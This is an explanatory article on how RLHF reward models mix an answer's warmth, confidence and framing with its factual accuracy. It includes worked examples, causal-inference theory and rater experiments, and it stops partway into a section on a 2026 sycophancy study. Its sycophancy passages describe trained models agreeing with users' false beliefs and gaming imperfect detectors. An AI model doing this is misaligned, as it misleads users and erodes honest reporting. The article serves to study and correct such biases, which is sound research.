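# Separating warmth and framing from factual content in reward models

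## How reward models learn from preferences and where tone enters

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how much people would prefer that answer to others. Developers use these scores to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

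A reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between them. Those choices depend on what each answer claims and on its framing, meaning its friendliness, confidence, emotional tone and layout. Because a single score reflects both, a false answer in a kind voice can outscore a true answer in a flat one, and training then favours the false answer. Researchers working on separating warmth and framing from factual content study how often this happens and whether a reward model can score an answer's facts without being influenced by its tone.

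### Preference data

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer a rater preferred. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had labellers write demonstrations of good behaviour and rank several outputs from its models, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results.

Some of a reward model's sensitivity to tone is intended, because tone is part of the reason for collecting comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, lists politeness and tone among the qualities that are hard to capture in a single "correct" answer. Raters find it much easier to say which of two answers does better.

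Many rating interfaces record how strongly a rater prefers an answer as well as which answer they prefer. Some use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others, as in Anthropic's early work, use an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers usually discard the strength and keep only which answer the rater preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (distinct from the survey of the same title) adds that the chosen answer often isn't correct in any absolute sense. The rater only preferred it to the other answer shown, and both may be wrong.

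In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, two models answered a question about who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, in full sentences, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer, more courteous and more cautious. The label does not record which of these differences led to the preference.

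Many developers now prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to compare the answers in place of a human rater. The RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's textbook, reprints an influential early judge prompt. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors, and the judge must then give a single verdict of A, B or a tie.

### From comparisons to a score

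To turn comparisons into scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This function converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give σ(0), or 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

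The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over the pairs in the data. The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

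Because only differences between scores enter the formula, adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measure. The procedure also doesn't measure truth separately, so an answer's accuracy affects its score only as much as accuracy influenced the raters. The same is true of everything else they noticed. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists what the single score combines: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the rating interface.

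### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone who has had a cold for two days asks whether antibiotics would help them recover sooner. Antibiotics would not help, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. An answer can be correct or wrong, and either plain or warm in tone, so there are four possible answers.

| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "No. Antibiotics won't shorten a cold." | "I'm so sorry you're feeling rough. Antibiotics won't shorten a cold, I'm afraid. I really hope you feel better soon!" |
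| Wrong | "Yes. Antibiotics will shorten a cold." | "I'm so sorry you're feeling rough. Antibiotics will shorten a cold, happily. I really hope you feel better soon!" |

Suppose that raters give correctness a weight of 1.2 and each step of warmth a weight of 0.5 (these weights are invented), and that the warm answers are three steps warmer than the plain ones. The score is then r = 1.2c + 0.5w, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the number of steps of warmth above a plain answer. The correct plain answer scores 1.2, the wrong plain answer 0, the correct warm answer 2.7 and the wrong warm answer 1.5.

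When two answers are equally warm, these raters choose the correct one over the wrong one with probability σ(1.2), about 77%. But they choose the wrong warm answer over the correct plain one with probability σ(1.5 − 1.2), about 57%. They would be equally likely to choose either answer if the wrong one were 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 steps warmer. With only two steps of extra warmth, they would choose the wrong answer about 45% of the time.

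A weighted sum of features like this is also the simplest reward model in the statistical literature. Liu and colleagues show that fitting such a model to labels amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Given enough labels on varied pairs, this model would recover the weights 1.2 and 0.5. It would then represent its raters' preferences accurately but still rank a false answer above a true one.

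The recovered weights may not describe any individual rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people does not uncover a neutral "human preference"; the result depends on who the raters were and how the method combines their comparisons. If half the raters ignored warmth and the other half weighed it at 1.0 a step, the first half would choose the wrong warm answer over the correct plain one 23% of the time and the second half 86%, so it would win about 54% of comparisons overall. That is close to the 57% above, even though each of these raters has a firm preference.

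### What happens when the scores are put to use

Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways. One is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. If the candidates for the cold question include the wrong warm answer and the correct plain one but not the correct warm one, the system returns the wrong warm answer every time. Raters preferred that answer only 57% of the time, but selection depends on the order of the scores, regardless of how small the gap is.

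Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself by raising the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. According to Liu and colleagues, the ideal result is that each answer's new probability equals its old probability times e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where r is the answer's score and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the wrong warm answer scores 0.3 points higher than the correct plain one, training therefore multiplies its odds against the plain one by e^(0.3/τ), which is about 1.35 when τ is 1 and about 20 when τ is 0.1. Because the size of the gap matters as well as the order, even a warmth weight too small to reverse any ranking will make the policy warmer.

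The correct warm answer has the highest score of the four, so these scores do not always push a policy towards falsehood. A policy that can readily produce that answer will learn to give it under either method. But when the policy seldom finds the correct answer, or when the truth is unwelcome and hard to say warmly, warmth is an easier way to raise the score than correctness.

Beyond a certain point, raising an imperfect reward model's score begins to damage the real objective, an effect that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named overoptimization. The effect appeared with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection in experiments where a second, "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judgement. However, the two methods require different things of a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks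 every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. DPO still assumes that the labels reflect one hidden score per answer, as Liu and colleagues note, so a preference for warmth in the data still reaches the policy.

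### Tone preference and leakage

A rater can favour a warm answer for two reasons. The first is a tone preference, where the rater likes the tone and scores the answer higher overall without changing their judgement of its accuracy. The second is leakage, where the framing changes how accurate the answer seems even though its claims are the same.

A preference for one tone over another may be legitimate. The RLHF Book gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to stop overthinking it, while the other acknowledges the stress and suggests a quick practice run and some rest. Most people would want the second, and Lambert argues more generally that the style of information affects how well people take it in. In leakage, by contrast, the rater makes an error by believing a false statement because it came with sympathy, and would presumably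 want to change the label after learning the facts.

The overall label cannot tell the two apart, and a little algebra shows why. Let a rater's judged accuracy be c + λw, where λ is the amount of leakage per step of warmth. Let b be the rater's liking for each step of warmth as such. With a weight of 1.2 on judged accuracy, the overall score is

r = 1.2(c + λw) + bw = 1.2c + (1.2λ + b)w

The labels depend on λ and b only through the sum 1.2λ + b, which equals 0.5 in the example. A rater with no leakage (λ = 0) and b = 0.5 has the same sum as a rater with no liking for warmth (b = 0) and λ of about 0.42, so the two choose A over B with exactly the same probability for every possible pair of answers. A million more labels would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not help separate λ from b.

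Asking raters to score accuracy alone would distinguish a tone preference from leakage. A rater with a pure tone preference would give the wrong warm answer 0 and the correct plain one 1. A rater with pure leakage would give the wrong warm answer 3 × 0.42, or about 1.25, and so judge it more accurate than the correct one. Without separate accuracy scores, any method of splitting the 0.5 must assume something further about how tone and content relate.

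The remedy depends on the cause. Leakage makes the labels wrong about something the raters themselves care about, so better fact-checking by the raters would improve them. When the cause is a tone preference, the labels are accurate reports, and the developer has to decide how much accuracy people should be able to give up for kindness. Calling the preference legitimate doesn't remove that decision, because the false answer wins 57% of the time in either case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even in a wrong answer, which applies to both causes.

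### Kinds of framing

Warmth is wording that signals friendliness, empathy and good intent towards the user, like the sympathy in the answers about the cold. Sentiment is how positive or negative the text is overall, whoever it concerns. "Antibiotics are useless against a cold" and "antibiotics do not work against a cold" make the same claim. The first is harsher, but neither is warm. Formatting covers headings, bullet points, bold type and emoji.

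Confidence is hard to separate from factual content. "Antibiotics definitely won't help" and "antibiotics probably won't help" differ in tone, but "probably" also conveys how strong the evidence is. A rater who calls the first version more accurate may be responding to its tone or may know that the evidence is strong. Confidence counts as framing only when the change in wording doesn't change the stated degree of certainty, or when that certainty has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

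Length often accompanies these features and is even harder to classify as style or content, since a longer answer usually contains more claims. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, shows the scores that one reward model gave to three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing one word so that it wrongly named entanglement lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a decorative closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

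To attribute such a difference to framing, an experimenter needs a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of an answer that differ only in the attribute under study. Natural examples rarely meet this condition. The two replies to the nervous presenter differ in advice as well as warmth. The same book contrasts a one-sentence answer about sleep with a heavily formatted one that also includes several extra tips. In both examples, a preference for one answer over the other could be due to the content.

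Agreement with the user is a claim, so it does not belong on the list of framings. Suppose the person with the cold had written that antibiotics would surely clear it up. "Yes, they will" is false and agrees without any warmth, while "I can see why you'd hope so, and I'm sorry, but they won't" disagrees warmly. Sycophancy, in the sense of agreeing with or validating a user when the facts do not support it, therefore concerns what an answer asserts. Lambert's textbook uses the word more broadly, to include flattery, which can be pure framing, since a compliment on the question does not change whether the answer about antibiotics is true. A reward model that ignored tone perfectly could still favour the false "yes" if its raters liked to hear that they were right.

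## What theory says about separating content from tone

The causal effect of tone on a score is how much the score would change if an answer became warmer while its claims stayed the same. Defining this effect precisely shows what evidence could be used to estimate it, and why preference data often can't be.

### The effect of tone as a causal quantity

The effect of warmth on a reward model is

E[R(Y warm) − R(Y plain)]

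where "Y warm" and "Y plain" are two versions of one answer that make the same claims, R is the score, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. Statisticians call the two scores potential outcomes. In a drug trial, each patient would have one outcome with the drug and another without it, and the difference is the drug's effect on that patient. The doctor only ever sees one of the two, because the patient either took the drug or didn't. In the same way, a dataset usually contains an answer in only one tone.

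In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to reward models and explain why comparing the average scores of warm and plain answers in a dataset fails. In their example, the negative answers also happen to have more typos and sloppier formatting. The comparison then measures typos and formatting along with sentiment, and it can show a large effect even if the reward model ignores sentiment completely.

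In the example of the answers about the cold, the score is r = 1.2c + 0.5w, so three steps of warmth raise it by 1.5. If 90% of the warm answers in a dataset are correct but only 50% of the plain ones, their average scores are 2.58 and 0.60, and the shortcut of comparing averages puts the effect of warmth at 1.98. The extra 0.48 comes from the difference in correctness, so it would appear even if the reward model gave warmth no weight.

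A reward model can score two versions of the same response, whereas we can observe a patient only with or without a treatment, not both. Reber and colleagues use a language model to write the second version.

Even a correct average can hide a difference between warmth's effect on correct answers and its effect on wrong ones. Suppose warmth added 0.5 to correct answers and 2.5 to wrong ones. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the average effect would still be 1.5. But the wrong warm answer would now score 2.5 and the correct warm one 1.7, so the reward model would rank a false answer above every true one. Reber and colleagues make the related point that removing an attribute from answers that have it can have a substantially different effect from adding it to answers that lack it.

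### When preference data cannot identify the effect

Human raters are harder to study than reward models, because a developer often has only their past labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each prompt with its two answers as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Statisticians say that data identify an effect when an unlimited supply of the same kind of data would settle its value. Three conditions together guarantee this:

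- The label in the data is the one the rater would give to that pair.
- No hidden trait of the rater influences both which answers they see and which they prefer.
- Every combination of the features that matter has some chance of appearing.

Preference data can easily fail the last condition. Suppose every correct answer in the data is warm and every wrong one is plain. Then w = 3c, and the score 1.2c + 0.5w becomes 2.7c. Two models now fit the labels perfectly: one with a weight of 2.7 on correctness and none on warmth, and one with a weight of 0.9 per step of warmth and none on correctness. Their predictions differ only on pairs the data don't contain. Given a wrong warm answer and a correct plain one, the correctness-only model predicts that raters will choose the correct answer 94% of the time, and the warmth-only model predicts 6%. The true figure is 43%.

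*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a parallel from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

Real data are seldom this extreme, and a few exceptions are enough to make the effect identifiable in principle. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) makes the same distinction for text in general. No amount of data will identify the effect if some combinations can never occur, whereas combinations that are possible but scarce in the observed text only make the estimates less precise. For example, if one pair in 100 set a wrong warm answer against a correct plain one, 10,000 pairs would contain about 100 of them. Raters would choose the wrong answer in about 57 of these, with a margin of error of plus or minus ten or so. That would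 rule out both extreme models but leave open which answer most raters prefer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the harm from such scarcity on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a formula that weighted truthfulness at 1/4 and instruction-following at 3/4, and varied how closely the two were correlated in training.

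| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss as a statistical problem rather than a true failure of identification. Neither feature is a tone, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how much warmth contributes to it.

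More data of the same kind may not help. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports several tasks in which learned rewards predicted preferences accurately, but policies trained on them performed badly under the true reward at every dataset size. In some additional tasks, the learned reward went seriously wrong only with the smallest dataset.

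The condition about hidden traits can fail too, especially when users write their own prompts and then judge the replies. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. Warmth could work similarly. Anxious people may write emotional prompts, receive sympathetic replies, and value sympathy more than most people do. If so, their labels would overstate how much a typical user wants it.

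An analyst working from existing text also has to decide which answers are warm, usually with an imperfect classifier. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) studied questions such as whether polite complaints get faster responses. They proved that the classifier's errors shrink the estimated effect but do not reverse it, as long as the classifier is better than chance, the effect has the same sign everywhere and the analyst adjusts for the rest of the text. If 10% of the answers labelled warm were plain and 10% of those labelled plain were warm, a constant effect of 1.5 would be estimated as 1.2. Finding no effect with a poor classifier is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

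### Whether two tones can carry the same content

Separating content from tone assumes that an answer's claims can stay fixed while its tone changes. Some methods build in this assumption. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. It assumes that true quality depends only on the causal attributes. Tone is hard to place in either group because the same words often convey both tone and content.

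Hedges are a clear case because their content is measurable. Suppose two writers give the same answers to ten questions and get eight right. One says "definitely" each time, which claims 100% confidence, and the other says "probably", which might mean 80%. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, averages the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The confident writer scores 0.20 and the hedging writer 0.16. Deleting both words would make the two sets of answers identical and erase this difference in accuracy.

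Reassurance can also carry content. "You'll be back on your feet by the weekend" is a prediction that may turn out to be false, whereas "I really hope you feel better soon" predicts nothing. Sentiment is even harder to separate from content. Reber and colleagues show a rewrite that changes "worst movie" to "best movie" in a film review. This changes the sentiment as instructed, but it also reverses the review's claim, so a difference in reward between the two versions would not measure the effect of tone alone.

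Gui and Veitch (2022) formalize this difficulty in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. They divide a text into parts that depend only on the attribute under study (here, tone), parts that depend only on the text's other properties, and parts that depend on both. In the cold example, "I'm so sorry" is purely tone, "antibiotics act on bacteria" is purely content, and "you'll be back on your feet by the weekend" is both. They define the effect of tone as the change in outcome from varying only the purely tonal part.

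This definition makes the question well-posed but leaves out whatever a reassuring prediction contributes. Gui and Veitch acknowledge that other definitions are possible. Theirs also requires readers to perceive the tone the writer intended, which may not happen when sympathy comes across as condescension.

Research on framing in psychology suggests that even logically equivalent wordings can differ in content. People rate ground beef more highly when the label describes it as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Many accounts treat this as a bias, but Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative in which "75% lean" may imply that ground beef is usually less lean, so a listener who picks up on the implication is using real information.

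Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore propose a stricter standard. Two wordings carry the same information only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of wording. "Leakage" here refers to information about the speaker, not an error in judging accuracy. By this standard, a rater who trusts a confident answer more may be reasoning well if confident writers tend to know more. That inference fails once training rewards confident wording regardless of the evidence.

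Implied information may not explain every framing effect. In a classic problem about 600 lives at risk, one version states that 200 people will be saved but doesn't mention what happens to the other 400. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* found that such effects remain even when both versions describe the same outcomes in full. So some of the influence of wording probably comes from presentation alone.

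A warmer answer may also include different facts. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes equivalence framing, which presents the same facts from different perspectives, from emphasis framing, which draws attention to different true facts. An answer that uses emphasis framing can sound warmer by opening with "most colds clear up by themselves" and omitting the possible complications, and it would still pass a sentence-by-sentence fact check.

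"Same content, different tone" is thus a reasonable description of some changes, such as adding sympathy or a good wish, but not of changes to hedges, predictions or the choice of facts. An experimenter who wants a counterfactual pair has to check that the hedges, predictions, choice of facts and main claim all stayed the same.

### How optimization enlarges a small tone bonus

A small effect on the score can become a large effect on behaviour. With β in place of τ for the strength of the penalty, and π₀ for the starting policy, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). If warmth adds 0.2 to the score of an answer whose claims stay the same, then

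odds of warm over plain after training = odds before × e^(0.2/β)

With β = 0.05, the exponent is 4 and the odds grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Yet a score difference of 0.2 corresponds to raters choosing the warm answer only 55% of the time. The table shows the effect on a policy that starts out giving the warm version 10% of the time.

| β | Growth in the odds | Share of warm answers after training |
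|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 times | 86% |

Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so a β of 0.05 is a weak penalty for one reward model and a strong one for another whose scores cover a narrower range. In practice, training also doesn't reach the ideal result.

By the same arithmetic, correct answers keep their advantage if the reward model gives correctness enough weight. If correctness adds 1.2 and warmth 0.2, the wrong warm answer scores 1.0 less than the correct plain one, and with β = 0.05 its odds relative to the correct answer shrink by a factor of e²⁰. Optimization can favor a wrong answer when the error barely lowers the score. In the Schrödinger's cat example from RM-Bench, the wrong explanation with a decorative clause outscored the correct one by 0.18, which at the same β would multiply its odds by e^3.6,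 or about 37.

Best-of-n selection can amplify the effect of even a small reward bonus for warmth. If the candidates have equal content and each has a 10% chance of being warm, a set of 16 contains at least one warm answer 81% of the time. In those cases the system will return a warm answer, however small the bonus.

### Sycophancy as a worked case

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this calculation from a fixed bonus to any pattern of scores. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. For each group they take the average of e^(r/β), weighting each answer by how likely the starting policy is to give it. Call these averages m_agree and m_correct. If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, training changes that share by

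p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct)/Z

where Z = p·m_agree + (1 − p)·m_correct. Sycophancy on that prompt therefore increases exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, so a policy that is confident of the facts has less room to drift.

When optimization is weak, the condition reduces to comparing ordinary averages, so sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger optimization, rare high scores matter more and can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and 10% score 5. The correcting answers average only 0.5, so weak optimization (β = 10) slightly increases agreement. Under stronger optimization (β = 1), the corrections that score 5 carry enough weight that agreement falls.

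Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average score gap has the same sign as the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time and the remaining 10% beat it only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned scores favour correction.

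They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = max{0, β log(m_agree/m_correct)}

If agreement adds 0.2 to every score, λ is 0.2 and cancels the bonus exactly. The penalty gives the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one. It does not remove any sycophancy the policy had at the start. A developer would also need a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply their beliefs and answers can endorse them indirectly. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

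Shapira and colleagues leave empirical testing of this minimal correction to future work. They do cite earlier evidence from Papadatos and Freedman that penalizing agreement reduces sycophancy under best-of-n selection. The derivation would work equally well for a warmth detector, but the resulting correction would hold warmth at its starting level even where users reasonably want more.

Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's doubt or mistaken guess to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?".

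As these measurements predicted, best-of-n selection made a separate policy more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

It is less clear that agreement itself caused the higher scores. Shapira and colleagues produced the two groups of answers by instructing a language model either to support the user's stance and never acknowledge that the stance could be wrong, or to make factual accuracy the top priority. When a user suggested that muscle turns into fat without exercise, the agreeing answer began "Yes, you're basically right", and the correcting answer began "Actually, the correct answer is No". These openings differ in warmth as well as in what they assert.

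An appendix to the paper acknowledges that reward models may score assertive, positive or unhedged wording higher regardless of the facts, so part of the measured gap may reflect encouraging style. The experiment did not control for length or for the intensity of sentiment. The best-of-n test doesn't rule this out either, because agreeing answers from the separate policy may also have been more encouraging. Scoring agreeing and correcting answers in both an encouraging and a neutral tone would separate the effect of agreement from the effect of tone.

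## Experiments on how tone affects human judgements of accuracy

An experimenter can test whether tone affects judgements of accuracy by changing an answer's tone and asking people to judge only its accuracy. One experiment came close to this design, but it varied confidence rather than warmth.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared the errors that crowdworkers noticed in confident and cautious answers with the errors that experts found. The prompts asked five language models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions or answer how-to questions. To change the tone, the researchers added one of four instructions, which the crowdworkers did not see:

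- Low assertiveness: respond cautiously, defensively and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic.
- High assertiveness: respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable.
- Low complexity: use short words and simple language, as if talking to a child.
- High complexity: use long words and technical terms, as if an expert.

This produced 1,500 answers, including those from a baseline with no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, including factual errors and "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting information from the prompt. A second group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although this group also rated simpler answers as less assertive.

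Telling a model to sound confident may change both how many errors its answers contain and how many of those errors people notice. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 of the answers themselves for each kind of error, and used their own marks as the expert standard. The table shows the percentage of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Experts | Shortfall (percentage points) |
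|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Crowdworkers marked too few factual errors under every instruction, even though they were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p per pair of answers and typically a little over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on each pair. The shortfall was largest for assertive answers, where they marked errors at about an eleventh of the experts' rate, compared with more than half for cautious answers. They also marked too little inconsistency, with a shortfall of 16.7 points for assertive answers and 6.0 for cautious ones.

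Only part of this difference could arise because people who catch a fixed share of errors miss more of them in answers that contain more. In the baseline answers, crowdworkers marked about 21% as many errors as the experts. At that rate, they would have marked 5.2% of the assertive answers and 2.6% of the cautious ones. They actually marked 2.2% and 7.1%, so they saw more errors in the tone where the experts found fewer, which a fixed detection rate cannot explain.

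The experts' figures are less certain than the crowdworkers' because the experts checked only 300 answers across five conditions, or about 60 per condition. With refusals excluded, 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly 6 and 14 wrong answers, a difference that could be due to chance. But even if cautious and assertive answers were wrong equally often, that would not explain why crowdworkers marked factual errors about three times as often in the cautious ones.

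### Whether the experiment shows leakage

The instructions to answer cautiously or assertively changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the answers were not counterfactual pairs. The low-assertiveness instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison and found that including them did not significantly change the conclusions. Leaving them out could still make the comparison uneven, because if the models refused the harder prompts, the remaining cautious answers would be to easier ones.

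The remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Some contained different information. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model gave a recipe under the high-assertiveness instruction. Under the low-assertiveness instruction, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. A crowdworker who judged the second answer less accurate might have been reacting to the change in content rather than the tone.

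Crowdworkers may also have taken hedging as a sign that an answer was less reliable, but the experts in this experiment did not find more errors in the cautious answers.

In an earlier test in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of an answer, which then affects how they judge its details.

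Cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings in the tone experiment, so a similar process may have made them seem less accurate. That would still be leakage, though indirect. Together, the results are good evidence that confident wording leads raters to miss errors, but the differences in content prevent a clean estimate of the size of the effect.

Crowdworkers marked factual errors at similar rates in simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%), and the shortfall was larger for the simple ones. The researchers had suggested that complex language might make a writer seem intelligent and the content therefore true, but it did not appear to make false claims more believable on its own.

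### Confidence and overall quality

Assertiveness also had a strong linear correlation with rated quality (0.68). This could reflect leakage, a preference for assertive tone, or a tendency to perceive good answers as more confident.

In a separate set of 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller effects. An overall preference can therefore understate factual errors, because raters miss many of them and the ones they notice lower the score relatively little.

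Asking raters to look for errors first may help with the second problem. Crowdworkers who had marked errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors than the scores of people who rated quality alone. Some of this difference may reflect people staying consistent with their own marks. Asking raters to look for errors first would also do nothing about the errors they missed because of confident wording.

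Hosking and colleagues also found that, at a given level of quality, Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave more assertive answers than the other models. They call this preliminary evidence that such training may increase assertiveness more than quality. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training.

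### What readers can infer from assertive wording

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) examined how closely the confidence of a model's wording matches the model's certainty, using political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. GPT-4 judged each statement true or false and explained its verdict. GPT-4o then wrote a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation, with instructions to keep its approximate length and all the supporting evidence.

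In an online survey, 467 people in the United States each rated four explanations from 0 ("not at all assertive") to 10 ("extremely assertive"). They perceived the three versions as the researchers intended. Their ratings correlated (0.59) with the scores of a GPT-4o model that the researchers had trained to measure assertiveness.

To measure the model's internal certainty, the researchers asked it for an uncertainty score with each verdict, then adjusted the scores on separate examples to match actual frequencies. People's ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of only 0.15 with the adjusted scores, so how sure an explanation sounded revealed little about the model's certainty.

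This figure is low partly because of the study's design. The rewrites changed the tone of two-thirds of the explanations without changing the model's certainty, which would weaken the overall correlation even if the original wording had matched that certainty well. Among the original explanations, the correlation was 0.19, and the survey was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.08).

An appendix plots certainty as the predicted probability that a statement is true, which raises a further difficulty. On that scale, the model is sure the statement is false at 0, least certain at 0.5, and sure it is true at 1, so an assertive explanation would suit either end. If the correlations used the same scale, they would be close to zero even for a model whose wording matched its certainty perfectly. The survey is therefore better evidence that people perceive differences in assertiveness than that those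 differences are uninformative.

Respondents did not rate how accurate the explanations were or how much they liked them, so the survey cannot show whether tone affects judgements of accuracy or whether people prefer a particular tone. People who perceive a tone are not necessarily influenced by it, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how assertive wording affects people's beliefs.

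### Agreement and warmth in personal advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that directly varied both warmth and agreement with the user. The experiments, on personal conflicts, involved 2,405 people in the United States and compared sycophantic answers, which affirmed the user's actions, with answers that disapproved of them.

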